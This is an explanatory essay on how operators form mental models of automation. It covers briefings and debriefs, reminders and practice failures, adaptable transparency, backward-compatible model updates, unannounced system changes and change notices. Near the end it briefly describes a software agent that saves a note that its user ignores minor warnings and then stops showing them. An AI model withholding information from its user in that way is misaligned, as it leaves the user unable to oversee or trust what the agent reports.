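An operator who reads an explanation during a task uses some of the attention that the automation was meant to free, a problem Christopher Miller discussed in a 2021 chapter. Some systems also act faster than anyone can read. Barber and colleagues add that operators with little attention to spare learn and remember less about how the system works, so an explanation during a busy period may take time and teach them little.

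Miller proposes displaced transparency, which means giving information before or after the task instead of during it. Suppose an agent makes 30 recommendations in a mission, and each saves the operator a minute of planning but comes with an explanation that takes 40 seconds to read. Reading all the explanations uses 20 of the 30 minutes saved. If a ten-minute briefing beforehand could explain how the agent chooses, the operator would save 20 minutes overall instead of ten, and would have the full 30 minutes available during the mission, when time is scarce.

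In a reconnaissance mission, for example, an uncrewed aircraft might have to photograph six bridges. Before take-off, the planning software shows the operator that the aircraft will skip a bridge if it might not have enough fuel to return, and will make a detour if it detects radar. During the flight, the message "Bridge 4 skipped: fuel" is then enough to explain the decision. Afterwards, the operator can ask why the aircraft skipped the bridge when it seemed to have plenty of fuel. The operator learns that the software allows a large margin for headwinds, and can expect the same decision on the next windy day.

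The briefing could not cover a convoy that appears on the fourth bridge halfway through the flight, or the aircraft's uncertainty about whether a shadow is a vehicle. Displaced transparency therefore reduces what the display has to show but cannot replace the display. Briefings also have to cover the right things, because if operators still need an explanation for every recommendation, the ten-minute briefing only adds to the time they spend.

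Operators may have no chance during a task to learn what they should have learned earlier. Skraaning and colleagues describe the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing assumed that MCAS would work reliably in the background. It left MCAS out of the training and operations manual for pilots moving to the new model, and pilots had no way to tell in the cockpit when MCAS was active. In two fatal accidents, faulty sensors triggered the software, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not understand.

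By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS after the first accident, and the second still happened. Knowing about a system beforehand may not be enough if it gives no sign of what it is doing. But Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that all automation should come with explanations for its operators. They point out that electronic stability control corrects skids without any explanation to drivers and saves thousands of lives a year. In their view, designers can hide a function only after testing it under realistic conditions, including with people at the controls.

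### The cycle of training, briefing, task and debrief

Barber and colleagues plan to spread information across four phases. Operators train once and then repeatedly go through a briefing, a task and a debrief. Training covers the system's design, purpose and intent as well as which buttons to press. The briefing explains how the system will approach the coming task and what the day's conditions mean for it. The debrief revisits particular moments in the task so operators can correct their mental models.

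The drone system shows why the phases need different content. When an action is unavailable, the existing system does not explain why. It may also act on its own under certain conditions, which confuses operators who do not know those conditions. Training could teach the conditions, a briefing could say whether they are likely to occur that day, and the display would then need only to show that the system has acted.

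Operators may also need guidance on when to use the system. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people learning an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. Participants who received early guidance on how to use the AI's help worked with it much more robustly than those who learned at their own pace. This supports a structured introduction, but success in a new logistics task does not show that the benefit lasts for months.

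Barber and colleagues expect the display to matter less as operators gain experience. As operators build up mental models and schemas, their information needs during the task "may become more subtle and communication more routine", so the display could be less cluttered and offer only occasional clarifications. This is plausible for the reasons behind routine actions, but much less so for limits that operators rarely encounter, which drivers in the ten-drive ACC study tended to forget.

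The paper proposes an experiment with six groups to find out which phases matter:

| Group | Training | Briefing | Task | Debrief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | No | No |

"Yes" means the phase includes the extra transparency. All groups would go through all four phases and repeat the last three several times while the researchers measured trust, reliance and shared understanding.

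Comparing groups 3 and 5, which differ only in what they see during the task, would best test the claim about subtler needs. If operators need less information as they gain experience, group 3 should start behind group 5 and then catch up. The missions would also have to include rare events, because group 3 could catch up on routine work and still be unprepared for them.

The design is weaker at showing what each phase contributes, because one phase can make up for another. If either a briefing or a debrief is enough to teach operators a limit, groups 2 and 4 will both learn it and do as well as group 5. Both phases would then look unnecessary, even though operators would not learn the limit if both were dropped. Adding groups that receive transparency in only one phase would reveal this.

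Barber and colleagues do not report running the experiment. SoarTech, the company where three of the four researchers worked, promised in a project summary to assess the benefits in simulation, but no results appear to have been published. The full cycle is therefore a reasonable design that still needs testing, although other studies support some of its parts.

### Debriefs, reminders and practice failures

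When operators intervene, they don't see what the automation would have done, but a debrief can supply some of that evidence. For example, a driver using ACC might brake for a motorcycle and then wonder whether they acted too soon. If the car had recorded its sensor data, it could show the driver that ACC had not detected the motorcycle. A recording cannot always show what would have happened next, but engineers could estimate this by replaying the recording through the software.

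Kenny and colleagues' study of a self-driving car gives some support for such replays, although it had no comparison group for them. Besides the events that surprised the operator, a debrief should include a few uneventful moments, some chosen by engineers and some at random. In that study, the car's routine stops for a cyclist hid a serious fault, and a driver without the explanatory display would have had no reason to report it.

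Reminders are cheaper, but their timing is difficult. Beggiato and colleagues recommended periodic reminders of limits that drivers had not met. Under the forgetting curve that Gebellí and colleagues used for their robot, *P* = e^(−*λt*), the chance of remembering a fact falls to a chosen minimum *P*_min after

*t* = −ln(*P*_min) / *λ*

A driver who has a 90 per cent chance of remembering a limit after a week has an 80 per cent chance after about 15 days. To keep the chance from falling below 80 per cent, a car with ten limits would have to give a reminder about every day and a half, and most drivers would soon ignore the reminders.

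It is probably better to tie reminders to circumstances. Before the first long drive of spring, while the driver is still parked, a car could show a reminder about ACC's limit with motorcycles, which is about to matter more. It could also show a question at the same time, such as what ACC will do if the vehicle ahead moves over and reveals a motorcycle. A driver can dismiss a written reminder without reading it, but a wrong answer would show that the driver had forgotten the limit or stopped believing in it.

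Drivers who no longer believe the warnings may need to see a failure. If a limit appears once in 500 drives, a commuter who makes 40 drives a month will take just over three years, on average, to encounter it three times. A simulator can present it three times in an afternoon. The National Academies list exposure to rare events as one advantage of simulation-based training.

The best evidence for such training among drivers comes from Carney and colleagues, who found that trained drivers responded faster to the slow motorcycle than owners who had used ACC for six months. But the trained drivers had only recently finished training, so the comparison does not show how long the advantage lasts or how often they would need a refresher. Researchers could find out by training a large group of owners and testing separate subgroups after one, three, six and 12 months, with half of each subgroup taking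 a short refresher before the test.

Practice failures can also make a system seem less reliable than it is. Someone who sees it fail in three of ten simulated events may conclude that it fails 30 per cent of the time and stop using it. Trainers should therefore tell drivers how often the failure really occurs and use the session to teach them to recognise the situations in which it happens. The practice failures should also vary, because a driver who has seen only failures involving motorcycles may not expect one involving a car that has drifted towards the shoulder.

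People who supervise software agents could practise catching mistakes during their ordinary work. An employer could put a harmless mistake into a document awaiting approval, then reveal and remove it before anyone used the document. Doing this in a live database would be riskier. Unannounced tests could also make employees distrust the employer more than the agent. Telling employees in advance that tests will occur, but not when, would reduce this distrust and might keep them more alert.

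### What operators need at each stage

The evidence suggests telling operators different things, at different times, in each of four stages of use. An entry is marked "tested" if a study compared people with and without something close to it, and "inferred" if it follows from other findings.

| Stage | Content | Timing | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First days | Purpose, the operator's own duties and limits that they can recognise | Before first use | Drivers with a realistic description of ACC kept their trust and watched for failures from the start | Tested in a simulator |
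| First days | Guided practice in when to use the system | First sessions | Lange and colleagues found more robust teamwork | Tested on one logistics task |
| Routine use | Current state, and a clear reason for each recommendation | During the task | Mercado and colleagues; the first RoboLeader experiment | Tested, but not over months |
| Routine use | Shorter routine reasons, with exceptions and uncertainty still in full | During the task, as understanding improves | Barber and colleagues' proposal; the failing-robot study | Mostly inferred |
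| After a surprise | What the operator must do now | Immediately | Time pressure leaves little room for more | Inferred |
| After a surprise | The cause, what the system had detected and where else this could happen | As soon as the operator is free | Kenny and colleagues' replays | Partly tested, without a comparison group |
| After a long quiet period | Limits that the operator has not met recently | Before work in which they matter | Drivers forgot limits that they did not meet | Inferred |
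| After a long quiet period | Practice with several rare failures | In a simulator, at intervals still to be determined | Trained drivers reacted faster than experienced owners | Training tested; refreshers inferred |

Notices of updates belong at every stage, because a system can change on any day.

The table's advice on reminding operators after a quiet period has the least direct support, although this is probably where experienced operators need the most help. Researchers can test a first description or a new display in an afternoon, but to test these reminders they have to wait through a quiet period. An organisation that uses automation every day could fill this gap by giving some operators refresher training several months before others, and comparing how the two groups handle a simulated failure before the second group is trained.

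The entries also have to suit the operator's job, because not every operator can safely stop during the work to look at an explanation. A driver may have to wait until after parking, whereas an office worker can usually pause a software agent and ask it a question.

### Who decides how much the operator sees

A system can show every operator the same information, let operators choose how much they see, or adjust the amount itself. The first option, fixed transparency, is the simplest, and operators know what to expect from it. But its messages are likely to be too brief for new drivers or too long for experienced ones.

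One possible solution is to let operators choose how much information they receive, as Barber and colleagues' design does in every phase. They cite evidence that flexibility in how people interact with automation, such as by voice or touch, can improve their work. But that flexibility is different from letting operators choose whether to receive information.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) compared operators who could choose their level of transparency with operators who had a fixed low or high level. Greater transparency helped operators use the automation more accurately, but letting them choose the level made them no more accurate than giving them a fixed one. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) reports a partly similar result for how much of the work the automation did. Operators performed better when that level was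 assigned to them than when they chose it.

Letting operators choose how much information a system gives them is a poor safeguard, and it could become more harmful as they grow confident. Barber and colleagues warn that control over transparency may make badly calibrated trust worse, because an operator who overestimates a system has little reason to ask for more information. If all the confident drivers in Carney and colleagues' study had turned off information about limits, most of the drivers with weak mental models would have lost it.

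System-adapted transparency could avoid this if the system measured operators' understanding by their predictions rather than their confidence. The RoboLeader experiments offer some support for adaptation, since the effect of explanations depended on what participants knew about the route and how prone they were to complacency. Chen and colleagues suggest adjusting the amount of reasoning displayed to suit both factors. But if the system wrongly classifies an operator as understanding a limit, it will hide the message that the operator needs.

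Adaptation also makes missing information harder to interpret. If a robot stops displaying its uncertainty, the operator may not know whether the uncertainty has fallen or the display now omits it as no longer necessary. The operator then needs a mental model of the display as well as of the robot.

A mixed arrangement would reduce these risks. Operators could shorten the reasons given for routine actions and choose between speech and text, but the system would always show its current state, relevant exceptions and uncertainty. It could add an explanation when an operator's prediction was wrong, and would suggest turning explanations off only after a series of correct predictions, including some about rare cases. A driver who wanted fewer messages about ACC could hide the reason for each change of speed, but not the indicator that the car has detected nothing ahead.

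## What happens to the model when the system changes

Operators learn from one version of a system, and the next version may behave differently. Carmakers can change a car's software overnight, and a software agent may switch to a new language model a few months after its user got used to the old one. Even if the new version is better overall, the operator's results can get worse, because the operator has learned where to trust the old version and may no longer check the cases in which the new one fails.

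### A better system and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes, so she may keep trusting the system on elderly patients and make wrong decisions about them.

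To measure this kind of disruption, Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

Suppose a tool copies figures from 100 invoices, 80 printed and 20 handwritten. The old version gets all the printed invoices right and all the handwritten ones wrong. The new version gets 90 right, 72 printed and 18 handwritten. Its compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.90, and it makes eight errors on printed invoices, which an experienced worker has stopped checking.

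| What the worker checks | Errors that get through with the old version | Errors that get through with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 10 |
| Handwritten invoices only | 0 | 8 |
| Every invoice | 0 | 0 |

The update helps the worker who knows nothing about the tool and hurts the one who understood it well. Many workers would be somewhere in between. If a worker checks a share *q* of the handwritten invoices and none of the printed ones, 20(1 − *q*) errors get through before the update and 8 + 2(1 − *q*) after it. The update therefore lets more errors through for anyone who was checking more than about 56 per cent of the handwritten invoices.

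A score of 0.90 is close to the lowest possible here, even though it sounds high. The new version makes only ten errors, so if all ten were on printed invoices, the score would still be 70/80, or 0.875. In the doctor's case, the new version makes two errors per 100 patients, so its score cannot fall below 93/95, or about 0.98, even if both errors are on elderly patients. Developers should therefore report the number of new errors and the kinds of cases they affect, along with the score.

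### The experiment with Marvin

Bansal and colleagues used a game to test the effect of updates. Online workers judged whether 150 objects were defective, and an AI partner called Marvin recommended an answer for each one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead compute the answer, which always gave the correct result but earned nothing. Marvin's errors followed a simple pattern, such as failing on every blue square, and workers had to discover it from the results.

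Halfway through the experiment, the accuracy of Marvin, the automated partner, rose from 80 to 85 per cent. One group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example, instead of all blue squares. This update improved results. In another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These workers did worse than workers whose Marvin never changed, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

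A worker who knew the old pattern could lose most of their earnings after the update. Before it, they would earn $3.20 per 100 objects by accepting the 80 right answers and computing the rest. Suppose all 15 of the new version's errors fall among the 80 objects this worker accepts. If the worker doesn't adjust, 65 right answers earn $2.60 and 15 wrong ones cost $2.40, which leaves 20 cents. Someone who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would earn $1.00.

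Performance stabilized again as the game went on. But the workers saw the result of every decision, whereas an office worker may not hear about a wrong invoice for weeks. The game also prevented them from judging the objects themselves, so they couldn't spot an odd recommendation the way a doctor might.

Incompatible updates also occur outside games. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first of each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second always performed better overall, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Most real updates probably replace a better model than one trained on 200 examples, so these scores may be unusually low.

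Developers can reduce the problem during training. A classifier learns by minimising a loss *L*, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

*L*_c = *L* + *λD*

*D* is the loss counted a second time, only on cases that the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much these cases matter. A higher *λ* discourages new errors but somewhat reduces accuracy. In tests, developers could often gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss.

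The best trade-off also depends on the operator, because a new error matters only if it occurs where that person trusts the system. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method to individual users, with uneven results. In one test, a version of the method improved the trade-off by 72 per cent for one simulated user and worsened it by 21 per cent for another.

### Whether people notice an unannounced change

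Operators could protect themselves by checking more after an update, if they knew it had happened. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice an unannounced change. The researchers asked 252 people to use facial recognition to look for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches. For each search, the researchers randomly used either a Microsoft system from 2017 or its 2021 successor, and participants then judged whether the system had changed since the previous search.

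The old system returned an average of 378 possible matches, and the new one returned 20. Participants could see these numbers side by side when they made their judgement, yet they were right only 49 per cent of the time.

| | Participants said "different" | Participants said "same" |
|---|---|---|
| The system had changed | 57% | 43% |
| The system had not changed | 62% | 38% |

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at noticing change than continuity. But participants said "different" slightly more often when nothing had changed than when something had, so they seem to have had a tendency to report change rather than any ability to detect it. Most searches used a new portrait, and participants may have attributed the number of results to the portrait.

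Participants' answers depended on how accurate each system had seemed, although the article contains opposite interpretations of the direction of this effect. The number of results and the waiting time, which the researchers sometimes deliberately lengthened, did not significantly predict the answers. One participant thought a system had changed because it now seemed to consider ethnic features. Another assumed a system was the same because it had found the same two matches.

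The update still affected what people did. With the new system they spent about 17 seconds less on each search and scrolled through about 12 fewer results, but took slightly longer over each comparison. They also rated it more accurate (34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100). Believing that the system had changed made almost no difference to their behaviour, except that they scrolled through about two more results. People apparently adapted to the results they saw without recognising that the system had changed.

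Mohanty and colleagues describe the benefit to performance as minimal. Participants found 63 per cent of the correct matches in the new system's results, compared with 56 per cent in the old system's, and their precision did not differ significantly. However, these percentages leave out matches that the system failed to retrieve. In a separate test, the old system retrieved 54 per cent of the correct matches in the collection and the new one 76 per cent. Multiplying the percentages gives a rough estimate that people found 30 per cent of all the matches with the old system and 48 per cent with the new one, so the update appears to have helped considerably.

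That is compatible with the experiment with Marvin, because participants in the portrait study had only just started using the old system and had few settled expectations for the new one to violate. Someone who had used one version for months might notice more differences, and would also have more to unlearn.

### When users know that something is new

In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits. For two weeks they could switch between the old and new systems. They knew which system they were using but were not told how the new one differed. They preferred the new system for 54 of 100 photographs, the old one for 27, and both for 19. Some valued the new system's shorter list of results, while others enjoyed looking through a long one or had seen the old system find a match that the new one missed.

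Users contradicted one another when explaining how the new system differed from the old one. One user thought the new system concentrated on facial hair, another on eyes and noses, and a third on hairstyles. Some thought the old system was slower, although both took the same time. Ten people are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but these users clearly did not reach a shared or reliable understanding of what had changed from the label "new".

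### How long old experience lasts

An operator who knows about an update can decide how much their old experience still counts. Suppose that the worker with the invoice tool has never seen an error on a printed invoice, and treats this record as worth *S* invoices. After *n* more checks, with the new version getting 90 per cent right, the worker's estimate of its accuracy will on average be

(*S* + 0.9*n*) / (*S* + *n*)

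If a check takes one minute and a missed error adds 20 minutes of work, checking is worthwhile once the worker's estimate of the system's accuracy falls below 95 per cent. This happens after about *S* further checks, where *S* is the number of invoices the worker treats the old record as worth. A worker who treats it as worth 200 needs about 200 checks to change their mind, while one who hears about the update and treats it as worth ten needs about ten. In either case, the estimate falls this far only if the worker is already checking printed invoices.

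People's stated beliefs also change less steadily than the formula implies. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) analysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Their estimate stayed exactly the same 67 per cent of the time.

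People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they expected. A single error where the operator expected none might therefore prompt a rethink, provided the operator sees it. However, this study did not involve system updates, and Biswas and colleagues point out that people who left their estimate unchanged may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to report it.

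### Updates to cars and language models

In September 2023 Tesla released a new test version of its Full Self-Driving software. Mohanty and colleagues recount that one driver had to intervene when the car suddenly swerved towards a motorway median at high speed. Several others reported similar problems, and drivers were confused about what had changed. Such reports show that an update can confuse drivers, but not how often the problem occurred or whether the previous version would have done the same.

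After an update to adaptive cruise control (ACC), trusting the system too little is usually less dangerous than trusting it too much. If the car can now detect motorcycles, a driver who still brakes for them loses a little comfort. If the old version always slowed for lorries and the new one sometimes misses them, a driver with months of experience has good reason to expect the car to brake, and may wait too long before braking.

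Updates that add functions can also change what the driver has to watch. Huang and colleagues distinguish ACC, which a driver can judge from what the car is doing at that moment, from functions such as automatic lane changing, which require a broader understanding of the traffic. A driver who checks only the gap ahead would not be ready to supervise automatic lane changes.

When developers replace a language model, users may also have to change their workarounds. Users of the tweet-writing workflow had developed habits to make up for GPT-4's weaknesses. With a newer model, those habits might be unnecessary or make the results worse. Users would discover this only by trying the task without them, which they have little reason to do while the results are acceptable.

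Users of language models sometimes react strongly to changes. Mohanty and colleagues mention Reddit discussions of apparent changes in the code GitHub Copilot suggested, and a backlash among users of the companion chatbot Replika when updates altered how it conversed. Complaints alone are weak evidence that a developer has changed something, since participants in the portrait study often reported changes that had not happened. A user who suspects a change could rerun saved requests several times each and compare the answers with the old ones. The repetition is needed because a language model may answer differently even when nobody has changed it.

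### Partners that adapt to one person

Some systems change without a new version because they store information about the user and use it to adjust their answers. Two people who use the same product may need different mental models of it, and advice from a colleague may no longer apply.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this personalisation over five days. In the study, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a language model about relationships. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that received no personal information, summaries of that person's previous conversations, or a profile based on a questionnaire.

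Repeated use had a larger effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. People's impressions of a partner can therefore change even when it retains nothing about them, so seeming more competent over time is poor evidence that a system has learned anything.

However, five days of conversation about relationships may be weak evidence about months of work with a software agent. Participants also answered similar questions every day, which may have changed their answers. The researchers excluded people who missed a session, so if those who disliked the AI were more likely to drop out, the results would be skewed in its favour.

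Users may also notice real adaptation but misunderstand what has changed. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) argue this about companion chatbots in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*. They call a change constitutive if it alters the partner itself, as a friendship alters a person, and configurative if it alters only stored text or settings that someone can edit. In their account, conversations make only configurative changes to companion chatbots, but users tend to assume the changes are constitutive.

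Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday about an exam. The software saves a note and on Tuesday includes it in the text the language model receives, so the chatbot asks how the exam went. The language model has not changed. If the user deletes the note, the chatbot will probably not ask. Even a good-morning message may come from a timer that prompts the model to write one.

Fabes and colleagues make a conceptual argument and support it with research on how the systems work. They did not test what users believe. Whether a change can be edited is also separate from how long it lasts. A saved note can last for years, while a developer can replace the language model next month. A user upset by an update may understand the mechanism well but miss how the chatbot used to talk.

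The distinction still helps predict behaviour. An operator who has corrected a software agent may think the mistake is gone for good, when the software has only saved an instruction that may not carry over to another project or account. Fabes and colleagues also cite evidence that such corrections can suppress a biased tendency without removing it, so it may return in circumstances the correction did not cover.

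A saved note can also lead an agent to withhold information from its user, for example if the agent records that the user ignores minor warnings and then stops showing them.

### What a useful change notice contains

Operators need to know what behaves differently, which of their old expectations no longer hold, and how they can check. "Improved vehicle detection" covers none of these properly. The examples below are for an imaginary update to ACC:

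| What the driver needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| What behaves differently | The car now slows for most motorcycles directly ahead |
| Which old expectation fails | The car may lose the vehicle ahead for a few seconds when entering a tunnel, which the previous version did not do |
| How to check | The vehicle symbol on the dashboard goes out when this happens, so watch it at the entrance and be ready to brake |

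The second row matters most for safety, but it is also the hardest to write and probably the one developers are most tempted to leave out. Mohanty and colleagues note that developers cannot test a system in every setting where people use it, and they recommend describing the practical effects of an update instead of just promising better accuracy. If the new errors have something in common, as in the tunnel, the developer can name it. If they are scattered, the best advice may be to check more for a while, including cases that used to be safe.

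A demonstration can make the difference clearer. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to train a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves and the researchers offered a new version that fitted the corrections. The analysis covered 280 people. For some, the new version replaced the old one automatically, and they received only a written notice. The others watched both versions side by side and chose which to keep.

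When the new version was worse overall, people correctly rejected it 73 per cent of the time if they had seen the two versions on the grid where the versions' scores differed most. Those who had seen them on the grid they had just used for training rejected it only 42 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm. Satisfaction with the two kinds of demonstration did not differ significantly, so asking users which kind they liked would not have identified the better one.

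People who received only a notice could not reject an update, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have judged updates from a notice alone. The method also requires a way to score both versions. One version could do better on the grid with the biggest difference but worse on most others. A carmaker using this approach should therefore wait until the car is parked and show at least one situation where the new version does better and one where it does worse.

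After a system changes, operators who can check it safely should start with the cases where they used to trust it. If a new invoice tool gets one printed invoice in ten wrong, checking 20 printed invoices at random gives an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Keeping the old version available for a few weeks would let the worker compare both versions on the same invoices and switch back if necessary.

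When a system adapts to one person, the notice of the change has to include the preference it saved. Before an agent starts hiding minor warnings, for example, it should show the user that preference, a list of the warnings it would have hidden last week, and a way to delete the preference.
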